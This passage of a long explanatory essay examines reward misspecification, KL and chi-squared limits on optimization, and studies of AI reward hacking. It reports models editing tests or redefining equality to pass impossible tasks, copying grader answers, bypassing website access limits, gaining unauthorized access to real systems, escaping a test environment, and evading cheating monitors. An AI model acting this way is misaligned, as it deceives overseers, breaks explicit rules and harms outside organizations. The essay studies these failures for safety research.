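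Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. They conclude that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K) and that developers should let K grow as log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. The table shows what this means for three budgets. Its last column assumes that one response in 100 suits a given prompt.

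| Budget K (nats) | Same budget in bits | Highest average gain | pM required | Comparisons if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.2σ | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 4.5σ | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 28.9 | 6.3σ | 485 million | 49 billion |

Each extra bit of optimization doubles the number of comparisons needed. Going from 5 to 20 nats doubles the highest possible gain but requires more than three million times as much data. At one comparison every ten seconds, 49 billion comparisons would take one annotator about 67,000 years.

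In this model, the extra optimization allowed by too large a budget is useless but need not do harm. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so its scores are correct on average for any policy the optimizer might choose. A trained reward model has no such guarantee, and the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves comes from scores that become too high on average under optimization.

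To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses to up to 1,000 prompts. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them with best-of-n, which amounts to at most about 8 nats. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

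For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%, and log M and √log M rise almost in proportion to each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted better in tests for the two larger proxies, but the two forms could not be distinguished for the smallest. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

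The assumption that rewards follow a bell curve is also only roughly true. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, so very bad responses were more common than equally extreme good ones. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak. Developers without a gold model would have to calculate the budget from p, which nobody has measured for human preferences.

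The formula concerns average reward, and avoiding catastrophe takes far more information. The formula allows a budget of 10 nats once pM reaches about 22,000. If a quantilizer uses the same 10 nats and the designers accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the rule m ≤ R·q limits missed catastrophes to about one in 220 million of the reference policy's responses. To confirm this by random checks, testers would have to examine about 660 million responses without finding a missed catastrophe. The whole evaluation by Aouad and colleagues used about a million responses, so it probably would not have included a failure this rare.

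### Why a KL budget can fail

A KL budget also gives weaker protection than a quantilizer of the same strength. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The reason is that a policy can occasionally produce enormous scores while adding almost no KL. Suppose the chance that a response scores above x is 1/x³ when x is large. A policy could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise produce responses that score above 10,000. This raises the average score by at least 100, with a KL of 0.22 nats. If the policy instead produces responses that score above a million once in 10,000 times, the average still rises by at least 100, but the KL is only 0.003 nats. Producing even higher scores even more rarely can bring the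 KL as close to zero as desired for the same gain. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an average gain of 100 would require at least 5,000 nats.

Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so on average it is hardly better by true values. But it produces the extreme responses far more often than the reference policy does. If those responses are catastrophic, even one in 10,000 may be too many.

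If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, this problem does not arise, and stronger optimization helps, as it does under selection above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with the highest possible scores under the larger model. The best one scored only about 2 points above the average response and was extremely improbable under the reference policy. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by about 13 nats, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

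This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, since many real-world quantities, such as a stock-trading agent's profits, are heavy-tailed. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the harmful policies, because the theorem shows only that they exist.

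Developers can prevent the problem by limiting each response's score. As in Goldilocks' law, a KL penalty leads the policy to reweight each response by e^(βU), where U is its proxy score and β here sets how strongly the score counts. If scores range from 0 to 10 and β is 1, no response can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. The rule for quantilizers then applies, with 1/22,000 in place of q. Capping only the policy's average score is not enough, because the policy can again reach the cap with the smallest KL penalty through a rare, enormous score.

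Limiting scores causes problems when the extremes matter. If a trading agent's reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed amount, the agent is penalized no more for bankruptcy than for losing that amount. Similarly, a water plan that drains half the aquifer might score the same as one that drains all of it.

### The chi-squared alternative

Another remedy is to replace KL with a measure that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. It uses the ratio of each option's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The χ² divergence is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1. An option that becomes a million times as likely counts as a million in this average, but only as about 14, the natural logarithm of a million, in the KL average.

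The difference is large for rare catastrophes. Suppose one in a billion of the reference policy's responses is a missed catastrophe. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to permit a quantilizer that keeps the top 37% of responses, which is 1 nat of optimization. For each limit, it gives the worst case, in which all the permitted change from the reference policy goes toward making these catastrophes more likely.

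| Limit on the policy | Highest possible chance of catastrophe | Rarity needed for a risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No response more than 2.72 times as likely | 2.7 in a billion | 1 in 27,000 |
| χ² divergence of at most 1.72 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 170 million |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 6% | 1 in 10⁴³⁴⁷ |

No boundary could meet the requirement in the last row, so a KL budget can protect against rare catastrophes only if something else, such as a limit on scores, stops the policy from concentrating on them.

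Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to relate optimization strength to the proxy's accuracy. They measure accuracy by the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. If G is the gain in proxy reward and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy, they prove that

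gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The proxy can be written as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error with a standard deviation of 1. A policy with a given χ² can raise the average of this error by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this maximum from the gain in proxy reward, then dividing by r, gives the bound.

For a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy scores follow a bell curve. With r at 0.9, keeping the top 20% guarantees a true gain of 0.59 standard deviations, but keeping the top 1% guarantees no gain, because the bound is negative. With r at 0.99, keeping the top 1% guarantees a gain of 1.27 standard deviations. Each further bit of selection roughly doubles χ², so the designer has to halve 1 − r² to keep the possible loss the same. Limiting that loss to one standard deviation requires an r of about 0.9995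 at 10 bits and 0.9999995 at 20 bits.

Tests on random samples can overstate this correlation because they miss rare disasters. Suppose a proxy is perfect except for one response in a million, whose true reward is 100 standard deviations lower than its score. The real correlation is about 0.995, but a test of 10,000 responses will almost certainly show a correlation of 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change how the penalty measures distance from the reference policy. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation, while theirs also compares the situations the policies get into. In a simulated insulin controller, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the optimized policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Each choice looked much like the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.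 The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many steps, where small changes in each decision can add up, as they can for quantilizers.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in four environments. Higher numbers are better. The χ² column compares situations and actions together, except in the RLHF task, where comparing actions alone is equivalent.

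| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up far worse than the reference policy every time. In the traffic task, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and the optimized cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The χ² penalty prevented such failures and usually did better than KL, though the difference in RLHF was small compared with the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the situations alone did best, at −10.24.

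Preventing the failure did not always make the system much more useful. With the χ² penalty, the insulin controller performed almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but the pandemic policy recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement, because staying close to a mediocre reference policy also rules out most of the better ones. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength required the true reward.

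Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on the "true" reward in the RLHF task because they found that enough optimization could exploit that reward model too. Gold scores are therefore reliable only up to the optimization strength at which the gold model starts to fail.

### Stopping early when the error is bounded

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically and derives a rule for when to stop optimizing. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

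Suppose the proxy and the true reward point in directions 60° apart. An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves straight along the proxy's direction. Each unit of movement adds 1 point of proxy reward and 0.5 points of true reward. The true reward rises at this stage for any angle below 90°.

Eventually the optimizer reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it. For the water authority, this might be when no leaks remain to repair and further savings have to come from something else. If the face forces the optimizer to turn 60° away from the proxy's direction, each unit of movement still adds 0.5 points of proxy reward. But if that turn is directly away from the true reward's direction, the optimizer is now moving at 120° to it, and each unit of movement reduces the true reward by 0.5 points. The optimizer changes direction again at each new face, with the same risk.

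Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the optimizer's current direction. The true reward can fall only if θ + φ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The designer can measure cos φ, which is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement divided by the highest possible gain per unit. The stopping rule is therefore to stop optimizing when this ratio falls below sin θ.

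This rule permits more optimization when the target is more accurate. If θ is 60°, the optimizer has to stop when its rate of gain falls below 87% of the maximum. If θ is 10°, it can continue until the rate falls below 17%. Sin θ plays a similar role to √(1 − r²) in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but unlike r, θ does not give more weight to situations that are common under the reference policy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 situations. They drew pairs of random reward functions and mixed them to create proxies at various angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, but it never fell when they used the stopping rule. The 19.3% figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

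Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward function within the permitted angle could fall, even if most of the others would continue to rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Applying it to a large system would also be difficult, since someone has to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

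The guarantee no longer holds if the angle θ is larger than the designer believes, and in the worst case the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule. The researchers knew the angle in their simulations because they had created both rewards. For a real proxy, they suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

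If *Take Goodhart Seriously* is right that nobody can locate the breaking point of general-purpose AI in advance, then nobody can supply a reliable value for θ either. Part of the argument is that the breaking point depends on the tail of the proxy's error. Measuring that tail would require the true goal, which the designers could not write down.

Training on even a perfect objective would produce a model that departs from it, because a finite network cannot represent the ideal behavior exactly, finite data does not match the situations the system will meet, and training stops before it finds the best solution. A widely used system also changes its surroundings, as when a recommendation algorithm changes what its users like. Comparisons people made before its release may no longer describe the situations it faces.

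The paper considers it plausible that strongly optimizing such systems makes the outcome worse by default, because the error can grow in any respect the proxy leaves out. It also argues that capable agents would tend to resist correction, so developers might be unable to go back after passing the breaking point. It therefore calls for limiting optimization, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

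The measurements support part of this argument. Gao and colleagues' formula did predict the curve from 6 to 10 nats, so the peak in average reward can sometimes be predicted. But they needed gold scores to fit the formula, and the prediction covered the same kind of prompts and models. The claim that harmful tails are the default has less support, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Even with light-tailed scores, a disastrous response could still be selected, because it needs to score only slightly higher than the good ones.

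The proposed remedies have the same weakness as the methods they are meant to replace. Designers can't calculate how large a safety margin has to be unless they can locate the breaking point. Restricting the model's size may not help much either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with a fifth as many parameters peaked at almost the same KL as the larger one. A designer can set a limit without knowing the tail of the error by capping how much more likely any response may become than under the reference policy, as a quantilizer does. The designer must then estimate how often the reference policy produces a catastrophe that the learned reward misses.

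## Whether value knowledge keeps pace with capability in trained models

The calculations so far assume that designers put value knowledge into a target while optimization strength grows separately. In a language model, the two may grow together. A model trained on more human writing learns more about pumps and aquifers and about what people find harmful, so its boundary between harmful and acceptable outcomes might become more accurate as its search gets stronger. That accuracy would have to improve quickly, because each further bit of selection halves the share of missed catastrophes that a quantilizer can tolerate.

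### Three senses of value knowledge

Suppose the water authority's AI is a language model. When an official asks whether it would be wrong to drain an aquifer that the next generation will need, the model says yes and explains why. It has *recognition*, the ability to tell what people would call harmful. But its developers may have trained it on a score that counts only metered water, so that its *training target* lacks this knowledge. Even if the target did penalize draining aquifers, the model might still drain one when no permitted plan achieves the required saving. Its *conduct under pressure* is whether it holds back in such a case.

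Marklund and colleagues' theorems concern the target an agent optimizes, because an agent that purely maximizes a proxy ignores anything else it knows about values. Trained models are not pure maximizers, so their ability to recognize a value can influence what they do even when the target omits it. How much influence it has is an empirical question.

### More capable agents with a fixed target

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens when capability grows and value knowledge does not. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards, and evaluated the agents by a true reward that they never received. They measured capability mainly by parameter count, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the agents grew, and whether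 it fell suddenly.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
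| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

As in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic task, one of the proxies rewards average speed, although the designers want short commutes. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slows the other cars a little. Only the larger networks block the on-ramp, which raises the average speed but makes the average commute much longer. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have expected the larger ones to do this.

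The flawed proxies were not obviously bad, since Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most cases, even for agents that had already learned to exploit the difference between the two.

The number of parameters is only one measure of capability, and the results could differ with others. In the Atari game, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training helped at first and then did harm. The insulin result also depends on whose values count as true, since many patients would prefer the larger networks' treatment. Those networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the "true" reward fell because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

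Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported did poorly on at least one task. One ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic task but 45% of the time in the pandemic task, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

These agents were small networks whose only information about commuters or patients came from the simulation and the proxy. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both, which might change the result.

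### What models recognize

Few studies directly measure whether recognition improves with capability, and some of the optimism rests on impressions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want, but considers it a close call. Hubinger is still very worried about future models.

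In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) come closer to testing whether value knowledge keeps pace with capability. They gave coding agents tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. They then used language models to monitor the records of the agents' work for cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of it in short programming problems, but only 42–65% in larger, multi-file tasks. The misses may reflect a failure to notice cheating rather than a lack of knowledge that it is wrong. Either way, a boundary that relied on these monitors would let some cheating through, and more of it in the complicated work for which people want strong AI.

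A model can behave well without recognizing what safety requires. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Frontier models systematically scored high on the visible reward and worse on the safety objective, and some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. A model that looks safe for this reason might become less safe as it understands its situation better.

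More capable models also know more about the evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures whether a model distinguishes solving a task from passing the check, and whether it can find a way to exploit the difference. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 on this measure, and three models with 7 to 8 billion scored between 0.60 and 0.65. Training to follow instructions seemed to raise the score further. A more capable model may therefore understand both what people want and what will pass the check, and it needs the second kind of knowledge to exploit a flawed target.

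### What reaches the training target

Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the reward for any such task as a compression of what people want. If the program checks only the answer, a correct derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation get the same score, even though the model may be able to tell them apart.

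A model that admits it cannot solve a problem scores zero, while one that guesses with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this incentive is why models guess an answer and then check whether it fits, and suggests that developers should penalize the method as well as the result. No controlled training experiment has yet confirmed this explanation.

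Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives rare evidence of how accurate such targets are in practice. In the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments, each a task with its own reward, faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use. The problems ranged from rewards that a model could get by cheating to broken tasks. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The 10% is a share of training tasks, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophes, so it can't serve as a value of m. It does show how inaccurate a large training target can be, even at a company that checks it.

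Adding a value to the target creates another proxy. While training its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers. The model also began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

To find out how flawed targets affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations afterward, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons if a grader seemed to want it. The same model behaved better before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Training on 80 environments probably left the model able to recognize that attacking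 other people's computers is harmful, but gave it a stronger tendency to pursue the score.

### Cheating when a task is impossible

ImpossibleBench measures conduct under pressure more directly. Zhong and colleagues took existing programming tasks and changed the tests. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, for example 3 where the specification implies 2. In another, two tests require incompatible results. The instructions in the main experiment forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop and report any flawed test, so an agent that passes has broken an explicit rule.

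GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the larger tasks with one wrong test, compared with 2.9% of the short problems. When the larger tasks had incompatible tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%.

Many of the methods were nearest unblocked strategies. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and redefined what "equal" means so that any comparison would succeed, or counted how often a test had called their program and changed the answer accordingly. Zhong and colleagues blocked the edits, which had been the Claude models' main method, by making the test files read-only, but other methods still worked. Hiding the tests altogether reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance somewhat.

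Small changes to the situation greatly changed how often models cheated. On short problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. In the larger tasks, Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a phrase they could use to end the task and call for a human. This lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although the instructions had already told them to stop. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A model's behavior in one setting is thus a poor guide to its behavior in another, even when the rule is the same.

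More capable models generally had higher cheating rates. This is partly because the benchmark records only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as not cheating. One exception was that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Does exploitation grow with capability?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks that they can solve honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, extracting certain records from a large log file takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 instead found a folder containing the grader's data and copied the answers in two steps. Across 13 models, the rate of taking shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

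DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, exploited only 0.6% of the time. After that initial training, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned only by reinforcement learning. The two models should have much the same underlying knowledge, which suggests that the way developers apply optimization matters more. But the two training procedures differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

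The counts are also small. Each model faced 40 separate tasks and 35 chains containing another 140, so rates of 0.6% and 13.9% correspond to about 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks. With no exploits in 180 tasks, Sonnet 4.5's true rate could be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. Thaman also found that models with rates near zero exploited more on harder variants, so training seems to prevent exploitation mainly when an honest solution is manageable.

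Restricting access to things like the grader's folder lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing success. That implies the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The restrictions required no change in what the models knew or valued.

Among smaller models, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that the exploit rate rose sharply with size, from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 45–50% at 7 to 8 billion. Safety training could partly suppress the exploits, but the model still represented what the evaluator would accept. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found no such simple relation, and showed that a model's earlier training can matter more than its size. Only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was one of them, but the larger 7-billion-parameter version was not. The researchers then fine-tuned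 the models that had not learned to exploit the reward on examples that included some exploits. All of them learned to do so within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning, and two ended with exploit rates above 96%.

Some newer and stronger models have done much better on safety tests than older ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, describes a test in which the start of a coding session already led toward a destructive action. Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail.

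It is unclear how far such gains extend beyond the tests. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic still found agents that altered records, hid code changes or coached a person who was acting for them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being able to tell that they were in a test.

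More capable models have more exploits available to them, but how often they use them depends on their training, so the evidence does not support a single curve relating exploitation to capability. All the measured rates are far above one in a million, and under strong selection catastrophes would have to be at least that rare. However, most of these exploits are far more common and far less serious than a catastrophe would be.

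### How models treat restrictions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes what Claude did on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For instance, it found other ways to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and it got past limits in its own tool for fetching pages. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form or exploited a software flaw. Anthropic considers the effects minimal. It has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

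No list of catastrophes would have included these actions, but they are evidence of how a capable model treats a boundary set by someone else. A fee or an access limit is evidence of what the data's owner wants. A careful employee would infer that workarounds are off limits too, and would ask. Claude treated the restriction as if it covered only one route. If asked, it could very probably have explained why a website charges for its data, but it did not act on that knowledge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *June 2026 progress report*, which grades incidents partly by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended.

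How often a model oversteps depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or fewer than one per 100 million transcripts. All four occurred in security exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs, or 21%. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for these runs, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

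The two figures count different kinds of action, and most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do harm. But a designer who estimated m from ordinary transcripts would badly underestimate the risk in tasks that reward persistence. Anthropic points out that security exercises reward persistence, and that agents often look for routes outside the exercise when the intended one is broken. ImpossibleBench puts models in the same situation, but with test files instead of real systems.

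Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis identifies two failures, recklessness (a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task) and motivated reasoning. Claude had been told that everything in the exercises was simulated, and it may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that preserved this belief. A rule against attacking real systems doesn't protect them if the model can decide they aren't real. Selection can favor such judgments, as it can favor plans, because the reading of the evidence that lets the task continue leads to a higher score. The false instructions also made the mistake easier. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that one model did stop once it saw that its target was outside the exercise.

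### Low risk because of limited capability

If recognition does not reliably govern conduct, the present level of safety must come from something else. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

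The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and none of their conclusions changed. They judged only one company's models, as of July 2026.

Under the rule m ≤ R·q, this safety comes from weak optimization and does not require an accurate boundary. It lasts only as long as capability stays limited, so a developer who relies on it has to notice when the limit is gone, which is becoming more difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much wider access, METR agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of research. Later the same month,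 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Both did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

### Strong search with an exact check

Very strong search can be safe with almost no value knowledge if its only output is text that a computer can check exactly. The clearest example is the search for mathematical proofs.

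A proof checker accepts a text only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. It is therefore an almost exact proxy for whether a text proves a given statement, and its highest-scoring outputs are real proofs. Proof checking is much stricter than comparing final answers, where a guess can pass.

Suppose a base distribution of mathematical texts contains a valid proof once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, so that finding one takes about 1,000 bits of optimization. If the designers tolerate a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the catastrophes they failed to rule out can make up at most about one in 10³⁰⁵ of the base distribution, and no amount of testing could confirm that. But a text that only a proof checker reads can't drain an aquifer or depopulate a region. Because the base distribution contains no catastrophes to select, the designers can permit any amount of search without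 specifying which outcomes would be catastrophic.

They still have to state the theorem correctly. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Without the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A mistake like this wastes the agents' time or yields a proof of something nobody wanted. A strong search might also find a bug in the checker that lets a false proof pass. Both errors are serious for mathematics, but neither is catastrophic while the result is only text.

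An exact check is not enough without confinement. The security exercises in which Claude models reached real systems had an exact check for whether the agent had retrieved a particular piece of hidden data, but it didn't cover how the agent got the data. Agents that search for proofs also need computers and may have tools and network access, so they could reach real systems too if the quickest way to a proof was to use someone else's machines. Confinement can also fail under strong search. Anthropic refers to a disclosure by OpenAI that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment.

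The confinement also ends when people use the result. An AI could correctly prove that a pumping schedule minimizes metered water use under a given set of equations. If the equations leave out the aquifer, the water authority will drain it by following the schedule. To prevent this, someone has to know that the aquifer belongs in the equations, and the authority would have needed the same value knowledge to let the AI run the pumps safely.
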